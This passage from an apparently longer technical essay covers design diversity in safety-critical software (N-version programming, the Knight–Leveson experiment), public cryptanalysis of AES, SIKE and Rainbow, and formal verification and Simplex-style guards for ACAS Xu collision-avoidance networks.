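Designers who want diversity have to choose what to vary. The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, has three primary flight computers, each with three processors of different makes. Each make has its own compiler, but all the processors run software from the same source code. A flaw in one make of processor or in one compiler would therefore affect a third of the processors, while a mistake in the source code would affect them all. The Shuttle's designers instead wrote separate source code for the backup system,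 but used the same compiler and type of computer as in the primary system.

Some systems compare the outputs of two separately written programs without taking a vote. Knight and Leveson gave two examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, which are movable surfaces on the wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control points and signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Neither system had to determine which program was right, because each had a safe way to continue or stop.

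Some advocates of N-version programming argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because voting would compensate for the extra failures. Others wanted to simplify testing by running two versions on many inputs and assuming that they were correct whenever they agreed. One suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. These proposals would work only if separately written programs rarely failed on the same input, and nobody ran an experiment that could test this properly until the 1980s.

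### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. An earlier experiment had used a version of the specification, which let Knight and Leveson remove its ambiguities. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another and emailed corrections to everyone.

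Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults each time. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million new random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. On each input a program had to produce 241 values, and a single wrong value counted as a failure.

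The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. The worst failed on slightly under 1% of the inputs.

To test independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how often at least two programs should have failed on the same input. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, the chance that none of the 27 fails is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

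The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum of the probabilities of the 27 ways that can happen. The chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the failure rates in the experiment, this is about 127 inputs in a million, with typical random variation of about 11 either way.

On 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed, about ten times as many inputs as would be expected if the programs failed independently. The difference was 100.5 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

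Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed only 936 times in a million tests, so if the two programs had failed independently, they would probably never have failed together. Using the Irvine program as a backup would not have prevented any of the Virginia program's failures in these tests.

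Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but the cosine barely changes for angles near zero, so with limited precision two different angles can appear equal. Other programmers made a mistake in checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Three points do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

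Neither mistake came from the specification. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem lead different people to the same faults. Another possibility was that compilers and tests catch most of the unusual mistakes, so common misunderstandings make up a larger share of those that remain.

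Advocates of N-version programming objected to the experiment. The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, who had proposed the method with Liming Chen in the late 1970s, argued that a more disciplined process would have removed many of the shared faults before the programs went into use. Knight and Leveson had indeed imposed no development method on the students. The programs were also short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees.

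The original paper had already answered some of these points. The most experienced real-time programmer had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and his or her program shared several faults with others. Few projects could afford to write a large system twice, so they would probably duplicate only small critical parts, similar to the program in the experiment. Each test represented an unusual radar event, so a million tests corresponded to about twenty years of use. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson later accused some advocates of making inaccurate statements about their work.

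The criticism of the process has some merit, because better development could have reduced the number of faults. It gives less support to the assumption that separately written versions fail independently, because careful reviews might remove individual slips more easily than misunderstandings that the reviewers share. Avizienis and his colleague John Kelly had themselves found 21 related faults in an earlier experiment with several versions.

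Knight and Leveson's result applied to one program, and they did not know whether others would behave the same way. They claimed that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it fails to work. Until there was more evidence, they advised against using it in systems on which lives depend.

### Why separate programs fail together

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a mathematical explanation in 1985. They imagined the collection of all programs that different teams might write from one specification. Some inputs are harder than others. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the probability that a program picked at random from this collection fails on x.

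Now two teams each write a program, without any contact. Because the teams work independently, the chance that both programs fail on an input x is θ(x)². Inputs vary in use, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs.

The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranged, this gives the Eckhardt–Lee result:

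P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the two versions' failure rates, which is how often they would fail together if their failures were independent. The second term is zero only if every input is equally difficult. If difficulty varies, the second term is positive, and the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

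This happens even though the teams never influence each other. One program's failure is evidence that the input was hard, which makes it more likely that the other program failed too.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version has a 10% chance of failing on each one and never fails on the rest. A single version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the 1 in 1,000,000 that would hold if their failures were independent. The formula gives the same answer, with 0.000001 from the first term and 0.000099 from the variance.

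| Event | If failures were independent | If 1% of inputs are hard |
|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two versions both fail | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| At least two of three versions fail | 3 in 1,000,000 | 28 in 100,000 |
| Three versions all fail | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Adding the second version makes total failure ten times rarer, but it would be a thousand times rarer if the versions failed independently. A two-out-of-three vote fails only about 3.6 times less often than a single version, which is worse than a pair in which one correct version is enough. In the terms of the beta factor model, each version shares a tenth of its failures with any given other version. Unlike in that model, further versions continue to help, because each one has a 90% chance of being right on a hard input.

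The calculation also suggests that using different methods could make joint failures rarer. It assumes that both teams draw from the same collection of possible programs, and so find the same inputs difficult. If the teams use different methods, the covariance between the two sets of difficulties replaces the variance. The covariance measures whether inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is small if the difficulties are unrelated. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, it is negative, and joint failures are even rarer than independence predicts. For example, two teams that both calculate angles may make the same mistake about angles, but a team that tests for a straight line by calculating the area of a triangle can't make that mistake.

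Knight and Leveson similarly thought it might not be effective to keep teams apart and rely on chance to make their programs different. Hardware designers look for ways that several parts could fail together and change the design to prevent them, and Knight and Leveson suggested that software might need an equivalent.

### What diversity still gains

The experiment's published results are detailed enough to calculate how much the extra versions helped. On average, a program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. Across the 351 possible pairs of the 27 programs, both members failed on an average of about 13 inputs. That is about 36 times as many as we would expect if the programs failed independently, but 54 times fewer than the average for a single program.

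On average, a group of three programs had about 37 inputs on which at least two of them failed. A majority vote would therefore have cut the average failure rate by a factor of at least 19, while three copies of the same program would not have reduced it.

Part of this gain came from outvoting one bad program that caused half of all the failures. The median program failed only 97 times, so the improvement over a typical program was much smaller. The six programs that never failed would have done better alone than in most groups of three. But nobody could have picked them out with the 200 acceptance tests, since a program that fails on one in 1,000 inputs still passes all 200 about 82% of the time.

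Comparing two versions can be more useful than voting if the system has a safe state, as the railway in Gothenburg did. Two programs that fail on the same input may still give different wrong answers, and a comparison then detects the failure. Only matching wrong answers go unnoticed, so the 13 joint failures of an average pair are an upper limit on its undetected failures. The Shuttle had no safe state during ascent because it could not stop.

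Cost has always been an argument against the method, since three versions cost about three times as much as one, and the extra money could instead pay for more testing of a single program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions again, now that language models write programs cheaply. The Eckhardt–Lee argument implies that the benefit depends on whether the versions tend to fail on different inputs. Many programs from the same model might well reflect the same misunderstandings, as the students' programs did.

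Even when diversity clearly helps, it is hard to measure how much it helps in a system that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates. Engineers can measure how often each version fails, but to confirm how rarely both fail together, they would have to test the pair for as long as the 3/n rule requires, and assuming independence was supposed to make that test unnecessary.

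## Ciphers chosen by public attack

A cipher scrambles messages so that only someone with a secret key can read them. Unlike the Shuttle's computers in flight, a cipher always has opponents trying to defeat it, so cryptographers rely on adversarial testing more than most engineers do. They publish a design, invite everyone to attack it, and adopt it only if it survives for years. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), chosen this way in 2000, is still secure. Two later designs also survived years of public review, but attacks that ran on ordinary computers broke them in 2022.

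### Why designers publish

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers in a French military journal. The best known is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, so that only the key has to be secret. An army can replace a stolen key much faster than a whole cipher system. Kerckhoffs asked designers only to assume that opponents would learn the method, not to publish it. Publishing a cipher also lets outsiders look for flaws before anyone depends on it.

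In 1851, lock-makers did not publish books revealing how their locks worked, according to the Linda Hall Library. That year, during the Great Exhibition in London, the American locksmith A. C. Hobbs announced that he would pick a well-regarded lock made by Chubb. *Chubb Detector Lock* recounts that he opened it in 25 minutes in front of eleven witnesses, then relocked it in seven without damaging it. He then opened a lock made by Bramah, whose public challenge had stood for 61 years, which showed only that nobody as skilled as Hobbs had succeeded before. Hobbs worked for a competitor and picked locks as a sales tactic, but his demonstrations pushed both firms to improve. Two years later, the *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* printed the firms' replies to a question about what they had changed.

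Computer security has a similar tradition. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) listed eight design principles, which Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reproduced for a university course. The first, "economy of mechanism", is to keep a design as small and simple as possible. Ordinary users don't try to get where they shouldn't, so normal use doesn't expose the flaws that let intruders in. Finding those flaws requires inspecting the program line by line, which is practical only if the program is small.

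Open design was another of the principles. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that many people can review a published mechanism without weakening it, and that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. They also recorded a dissenting view, common among people used to military security, that a mechanism should not depend on secrecy but that a secret design still makes an attack harder and more likely to be detected. This argument is reasonable for an organisation with enough skilled reviewers of its own, but few organisations have them.

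### Fifteen candidates

By the 1990s the American encryption standard, DES, had become too weak because its keys were only 56 bits long. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found one by brute force in less than three days. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was responsible for the standard, had announced in January 1997 that it would choose a replacement in public. The new cipher had to be free to use worldwide, encrypt blocks of 128 bits and accept keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits.

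NIST accepted 15 candidates from teams in twelve countries in August 1998. *Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) describes serious weaknesses that outsiders reported in five of them within months. For example, one in 256 of the Hasty Pudding Cipher's 128-bit keys had about a billion equivalents that encrypted every message identically. An attacker could break LOKI97 with about 2⁵⁶ messages and their encrypted versions, which is far too many to collect in practice but far fewer than the number of possible keys.

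NIST confirmed several of these weaknesses itself. The five weakened candidates were also among the slowest, so NIST had little reason to keep them. It received no security analysis of some other candidates, so their lack of known flaws was only weak evidence that they were secure.

Many of the attackers were competitors. Vincent Rijmen, co-designer of the candidate Rijndael, and Lars Knudsen, co-designer of Serpent, attacked LOKI97. Designers of Serpent and Twofish helped break MAGENTA. In August 1999 NIST chose five finalists (MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish), and the teams then analysed one another's designs. Niels Ferguson of the Twofish team led an attack on weakened versions of Rijndael, and Eli Biham of the Serpent team analysed the core of MARS.

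Competitors make good testers because they have the necessary skill and want to succeed. Some teams also attacked their own designs. Twofish's designers found the only attacks on versions of their cipher that had fewer rounds but were otherwise unchanged. They also discovered that one of their published attacks did not work, and withdrew it.

### Measuring the safety margin

Nobody broke a complete version of any of the five finalists, so NIST needed another way to compare them. Each finalist repeats a basic scrambling step, called a round, many times, and cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer rounds to see how many they can break. In each round, Rijndael replaces every byte using a fixed table, shifts the rows of a grid of bytes, mixes the columns and combines the result with part of the key. It uses 10 rounds with a 128-bit key, 12 with a 192-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key.

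Rijndael's designers published an attack of this kind themselves. An attacker obtains the encryptions of 256 messages that are identical except for one byte, which takes each of its 256 possible values. After three rounds, combining the 256 bytes in any one position with XOR (binary addition without carrying) always gives zero.

In a four-round version, the attacker sees only the output of the fourth round, but he can guess one byte of that round's key, undo the round for one position and check whether the total is zero. The correct guess always passes, while a wrong guess passes about one time in 256, so a second batch of messages eliminates nearly all the wrong guesses. The attacker then repeats the check for the other bytes of the key.

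The cost of the best attacks rises quickly with more rounds. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001), in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, compiled these figures:

| Rounds of Rijndael | Chosen messages | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁹ | 2⁹ |
| 5 | 2¹¹ | 2⁴⁰ |
| 6 | about 2³⁵ | 2⁴⁴ |
| 7 | nearly all 2¹²⁸ possible messages | 2¹²⁰ |
| 10 (complete, with a 128-bit key) | no attack known in 2000 | up to 2¹²⁸ by trying every key |

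The attack on seven rounds has little practical use because it requires nearly every possible message and its encryption, and anyone who had those would have little need for the key. But attacks improve over time. Rijndael's designers had needed 2⁷² operations to break six rounds, and Ferguson and his co-authors cut this by a factor of more than 250 million. The unbroken rounds provide a safety margin against better attacks, much as an elevator's ropes are stronger than their load requires.

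| Finalist | Rounds in the complete cipher | Most rounds attacked by 2000 | NIST's view of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 16 core and 16 mixing | 11 core without mixing, or 5 core with it | High |
| RC6 | 20 | 15 | Adequate |
| Rijndael | 10, 12 or 14 | 7, 7 or 9 | Adequate |
| Serpent | 32 | 9 | High |
| Twofish | 16 | 6 | High |

These counts are a rough guide at best, partly because a round of Serpent changes the whole block, while Twofish needs two rounds to do so. The measure also penalises ciphers that attract more attention. Rijndael was based on an earlier cipher called Square, so analysts started with an attack they could extend. An unfamiliar design might look safer because nobody had yet worked out how to attack it. Nechvatal and colleagues called any estimate of the finalists' security "largely guesswork", as with every unbroken cipher.

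### How much simplicity counted

NIST listed simplicity among its criteria but ranked it below security. Nechvatal and colleagues found simplicity's effect on security hard to assess. A complicated cipher may be harder to attack, but a simple one is easier to analyse, so people can have more confidence in the analysis after a few years. RC6, which Nechvatal and colleagues had called "simple enough to memorize" after the first round, received praise for being easy to analyse. Critics said the complexity of MARS and Twofish had hindered analysis.

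The candidates' designers disagreed about what simplicity was. The MARS team pointed out that one programmer's version of MARS took fewer lines of code than his versions of Rijndael, Serpent or Twofish. RC6 has a short description but relies on multiplication, which is more complicated than most cipher operations. The MARS team also noted that an error in the published analysis of RC5, RC6's equally simple predecessor, had gone unnoticed for three years.

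Rijndael and Serpent combined the key with the data only by XOR, which made it easier to calculate how small changes in a message spread through the cipher. Simple operations also helped against attackers who measure the electricity a smart card uses to deduce its key. A common defence is to mix the data with random numbers during the calculation. In one study, this roughly doubled Rijndael's running time and increased MARS's nearly eightfold.

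NIST concluded that all five finalists were secure enough and that none was clearly the best. It chose Rijndael in October 2000 for its combination of security, speed and low memory use on many kinds of hardware. NIST left the number of rounds unchanged. Some commenters had wanted more, but they disagreed about how many, and a change would have made much of the performance testing obsolete. NIST published the standard in November 2001.

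AES has held up well since then. The best attack known on the complete cipher in normal use dates from 2011, when Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger found a way to recover a 128-bit key in about 2¹²⁶ operations. This is only about four times faster than trying every key, and later refinements have made little difference. Attackers who can obtain messages encrypted under several specially related 256-bit keys can now break all 14 rounds, up from 9 in 2000. That attack takes about 2¹⁰⁰ operations, and well-designed systems don't use keys related in this way.

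The reviewers missed a weakness in how programmers would implement AES. Nechvatal and colleagues, citing a study by Rijndael's designers, classified table lookups as "not vulnerable to timing attacks". But a processor reads recently used table entries faster than others, and in 2005 Daniel Bernstein used these timing differences to recover an AES key from a server. His attack did not rely on a flaw in the cipher's mathematics. Programmers now avoid such lookups where they can, and many processors have built-in instructions for AES.

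### SIKE and Rainbow

AES requires both parties to already have the same key. To agree on one over the internet, they use public-key methods based on mathematical problems that are hard for ordinary computers to solve. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind the most common methods, so in 2016 NIST invited proposals for replacements. It accepted 69 candidates the following year and asked the public to attack them.

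Rainbow was a method for digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. It was published in 2005 and was among the competition's finalists when Ward Beullens of IBM Research published an attack on it in February 2022. For the smallest parameters in Rainbow's second-round version, his attack recovered the secret key from the public key in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, was based on a 2011 scheme in which each party follows a secret path between elliptic curves and publishes where the path ends. On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round of study. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core and its largest version in less than a day.

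The scheme also required each party to publish how its secret path moved certain points on the curve. Castryck and Decru's attack combined this information with a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. The general problem of finding paths between curves remains hard, but SIKE depended on an easier version. The theorem was available throughout the competition, but none of the reviewers had seen that it applied.

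AES and SIKE both survived years of expert attention, but the evidence for AES was stronger. Cryptanalysts had spent decades attacking ciphers made of repeated rounds, and much of that experience applied to Rijndael. Far fewer people knew the mathematics behind SIKE. Attacks on AES have also improved gradually, and the number of rounds they reach gives some warning of a full break. SIKE had no comparable scale, because the attack that broke it bypassed the problem whose difficulty the designers had been measuring. Survival is therefore stronger evidence of security when the attackers are skilled and their methods are varied.

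In one respect the competition worked, because SIKE and Rainbow both failed before NIST had made either a standard.

### Combining methods and keeping a backup

During the AES competition, NIST considered choosing a second cipher in case the first was broken. Commenters distinguished a "hot backup", which every product would have to include, from a "cold backup", an approved alternative that products could leave out. NIST decided against both because manufacturers expected customers to demand even a cold backup, which would add cost. Products also already contained other ciphers, and nobody could predict whether a future breakthrough against the first cipher would also break the backup.

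In March 2025 NIST selected HQC as a backup for ML-KEM, the key-agreement standard it published in August 2024, in case someone finds a weakness in ML-KEM. ML-KEM is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while HQC is based on error-correcting codes. HQC needs larger messages and more computation, and NIST still recommends ML-KEM for general use. The HQC standard is not yet finished, and NIST expected at the time of selection to complete it in 2027.

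In April 2024 Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm that appeared to threaten lattice cryptography, and other researchers took eight days to find the mistake in it. The two methods are not entirely independent, because both hide a secret in a set of linear equations by adding small errors. A new technique for removing such errors might weaken both.

HQC is a cold backup, so it would not protect messages recorded before users switched to it. Hybrid key exchange is closer to a hot backup. The two parties agree on one secret with an established method, usually the elliptic-curve method X25519, and on another with ML-KEM, then feed both into a function that produces the key they use. If the function is sound, an attacker needs both secrets to learn the key. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the same idea, which they called "separation of privilege", and compared it to a safe-deposit box that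 needs two keys.

In 2019 Google and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, tested a hybrid of X25519 and SIKE on real connections. When SIKE failed three years later, X25519 still protected recordings of those connections. Because SIKE no longer provides any protection, a future quantum computer could expose them by breaking X25519. A hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM therefore has two effective layers against today's attackers but only one against an attacker with a large quantum computer. A faulty random-number generator could weaken both secrets at once, which would be a common-cause failure.

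Chrome and OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, now use hybrids by default, and Cloudflare reported in late 2025 that hybrids protected more than half of the traffic it received from human users. French and German agencies recommend them while the new methods are still young, but the American National Security Agency does not require them, and critics argue that they complicate what should be a temporary stage. The extra data is modest for most uses. An X25519 public key is 32 bytes, and the version of ML-KEM that browsers use adds 1,184 bytes. For now, the failure of SIKE seems a good reason to accept the extra data.

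### The limits of finding and fixing flaws

Even years of public attack cannot prove that a design is secure. By 1975 teams had tried to break into many general-purpose computer systems, and Saltzer and Schroeder reported that they had succeeded every time. They argued that security is hard to achieve because it is a negative requirement, meaning that the system must prevent every unauthorised action. Testing cannot establish this, because no list of tests covers everything an attacker might try.

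Fixing each flaw as it is found helps only if few remain. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and testers find and fix 50. If an attacker independently finds one of the original 1,000, there is a 95% chance that it still works. If the program had only 60 flaws, the same 50 fixes would cut that chance to about 17%. The fixes help more if testers and attackers tend to find the same flaws first, and less if the fixes introduce new ones.

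Some problems are part of the design. SIKE's designers could not restore its security just by using larger numbers, because the attack's running time grew too slowly. Researchers have since proposed related schemes that hide the points that were public in SIKE or change what the parties reveal. These are effectively new designs, so SIKE's years of review provide little evidence that they are secure.

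## Collision-avoidance networks and simple guards

Testing cannot prove that a cipher is secure, but a computer can sometimes check a small neural network on every input in a given range at once. Researchers developed much of this method, called formal verification, on experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved that the networks give sensible advice in many situations, but in some later simulations the same networks led an aircraft into a near collision. Engineers can also leave the network complex and add a guard, a simple controller that takes over before an accident becomes unavoidable.

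### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu uses seven inputs. Five describe the encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two are the time until the aircraft reach the same height and the system's last advisory. Once a second, the system chooses one of five advisories: a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) to the left or right, a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

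The designers calculated scores for all five options in millions of situations and stored them in a table. Even a heavily reduced version takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight-management computer has 512 megabytes of memory (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*).

Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to approximate the table, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to equal height. Each network has five inputs, six layers of 50 units, five outputs and about 13,000 weights. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reported that they performed as well as the table in simulation.

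The networks are much smaller than the table but no easier to check. An engineer can look up any entry in the table, whereas a network accepts any value in a continuous range, and testing it at one point does not show what it will output at nearby points.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote a program, *Reluplex*, to check the networks over whole ranges of inputs. Each of a network's 300 hidden units is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero if it is not. If we know which units are on, meaning their sums are positive, the network reduces to linear equations that a standard algorithm, the simplex method, can solve quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

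To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If a complete search finds none, the property holds for every input in the range, including those between any points that testers might have tried. For example, a toy network might output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the property might be that the output never exceeds 0.5 when x is between 0 and 0.4. Since x is never negative, the second unit always outputs zero and the network's output equals x, which is at most 0.4. The input range determines how both units behave, so the search doesn't have to try each combination of active and inactive units.

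Reluplex avoids most combinations in a similar way. It treats each unit's input and output as separate numbers, temporarily lets them be inconsistent, and fixes the inconsistencies one by one. If it has to fix the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, the limits determined whether each remaining unit was on or off.

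They checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (low scores are better) | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
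| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | Not given |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
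| Three other checks for consistent advice | 1 for each check | Proved | 83 hours |

The times add up to about ten days. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so the worst-case time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the network.

The two false properties had different explanations. The 35 networks are strongly biased towards repeating their last advice, even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues later judged this acceptable, so that property was stricter than it needed to be. The "weak left" failure was a real mismatch between the network and the table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

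Katz and colleagues also tested how small a change in the inputs could alter the advice. At one of five arbitrarily chosen points, they found a change of at most 0.05 in each input that altered the advice, and proved that no change of 0.025 or less could do so. At another point, they took about four hours to prove that no change up to 0.1 could alter the advice. They could prove a similar property for all inputs at once only on small networks.

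These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact calculations are usually at least ten times slower. It regularly measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this does not guarantee a correct result. The computer on an aircraft also rounds when it runs the network, possibly in a different way. The difference is tiny, but it could change which advisory the network gives when two have almost equal scores.

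### From single advisories to whole encounters

Each property in the table concerns a single piece of advice. An aircraft needs a series of advisories to avoid a collision, and each turn it makes changes the inputs for the next advisory. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that the networks prevented collisions from every starting position.

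Bak and Tran (2022) tried to supply one in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, constant speeds, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight. A near mid-air collision is defined as two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. They started from every such situation and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the near collision. If the search reached a position outside the system's range of 60,760 feet, they had found a complete path from a safe start to a near collision.

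Bak and Tran rounded the networks' inputs to keep the number of positions finite. They then took the paths they found and replayed them on the original networks, without rounding. They found near collisions that happened both with and without rounding, usually in less than a minute on a large server. In one, a faster intruder was approaching from behind. The aircraft was already moving out of its way, but the network turned it back into the intruder's path.

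Random testing found such failures much more slowly. Bak and Tran found an average of about 17 near collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters at a constant relative height, or 1 in 90,000. When the relative height changed, the rate was about 1 in 21 million. In 150 million random encounters at a constant relative height, they never found a near collision in which the aircraft with the networks flew faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

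Bak and Tran also proved a limited version safe. If the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the system rounds its inputs, no encounter that meets the assumptions leads to a near collision at any of the one-second checks. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. The method only runs the network on a finite list of inputs, so it works for a network of any design. However, the list becomes unmanageable if the network has many input variables.

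The tables themselves may not be a perfect standard either. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) found that several of the properties in the Reluplex study are false for the tables. Part of the disagreement may arise because they applied properties that Katz and colleagues had checked on one network to all five tables. Boniol and colleagues also compared five networks with the tables and found that they matched in 92–99% of the situations that needed no turn, but only 57–70% of those that did. The networks came from an early prototype, and the tables may have changed since then, so these figures probably overstate the errors of the original compression. An average over all situations would still have hidden the lower match rate where a turn was needed, because situations that need no turn are much more common.

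Boniol and colleagues then compressed the tables without a neural network. They used binary decision diagrams, which work like flowcharts of yes-or-no questions with identical branches merged. This reduced each 944-megabyte table to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes and preserved every advisory exactly. On a desktop computer, the diagrams were also faster on average than the networks. The original memory problem may therefore never have required a neural network for encounters with a single intruder. The diagrams cannot yet handle several intruders because they do not store the scores.

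Verification has improved since 2017, and researchers now compare their tools in a regular competition. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are widely used for images. But a 2026 review by Christensen and colleagues concluded that the tools give strong guarantees only for selected properties. It cited a 2023 comparison on aircraft collision avoidance in which no tool both handled large networks and always reached an answer. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) argues that even a proof about a network's response to small changes is not enough to show that the whole system is safe.

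### The Simplex architecture

*Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications* (Adler, Akram and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways to make a system with a neural network safe. Engineers can improve the network until it is dependable enough, or they can build a conventional supervisor so that safety no longer depends on the network. The difficulty with a supervisor is keeping it from reducing the system's performance too much.

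The computer scientist Lui Sha described such a supervisor, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It is unrelated to the simplex method in Reluplex. It pairs a complex controller that performs well but is hard to check with a simple one that performs less well but that engineers can analyse thoroughly. The two controllers are deliberately different, unlike the Boeing 777's processors, which all run the same source code.

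Before the system runs, engineers use a model of its physics to work out the recoverable states, which are those from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. The complex controller does the normal work. In each cycle, a switching rule checks whether the complex controller's next command could take the system out of the recoverable states. If it could, the simple controller takes over while it can still keep the system safe. The Shuttle's backup had a similar purpose, but the crew had to notice the problem and press a button.

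Suppose a neural network drives a car towards a wall. The simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. From a speed of v metres per second, it stops the car in v²/10 metres, so the recoverable states are those in which the wall is at least that far away. At 20 metres per second, this distance is 40 metres.

A guard that takes over only when the wall is 40 metres away could act too late, because the network controls the car between checks. Suppose the guard checks every half second and the network can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the car travels 10.25 metres before the next check and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 44.1 metres to stop, so the guard must take over if the wall is less than 54.35 metres away.

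If the wall is 60 metres away, the network keeps control for another half second. In the worst case, the car is then 49.75 metres from the wall and moving at 21 metres per second, so the guard brakes and the car stops 5.65 metres short. The calculation doesn't depend on how the network chose its commands, so the result would be the same if the network had billions of weights or an attacker controlled it.

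The calculation does depend on the sensors and the brakes:

| Conditions the guard allows for at 20 metres per second | Distance at which it must take over |
|---|---|
| Exact measurements and immediate braking | 54 metres |
| Errors of 0.5 metres per second in speed and 2 metres in distance, and a braking delay of 0.2 seconds | 63 metres |
| The same errors and delay, on a wet road that halves the braking force | 109 metres |

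A guard that allows for a wet road will often brake unnecessarily. A guard that assumes a dry road can let the car hit the wall at about 15 metres per second if the road is wet. The Glória's brakes failed for a similar reason, because they could hold its car only while the cable was intact.

The guard also has to fail independently of the network. A sensor fault that gave both wrong data would be a common-cause failure, and a more reliable guard program would not prevent it. Giving the guard its own sensor, preferably of a different kind, would help more.

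### A network with a list of its mistakes

Christensen and colleagues tested a collision-avoidance guard, which they call a Safety Net, that differs from Simplex in how it decides when to take over. It combines a neural network with a small table that lists every input for which the network gives the wrong advice, together with the right advice. The system checks the table first and uses the network only if the input is not there.

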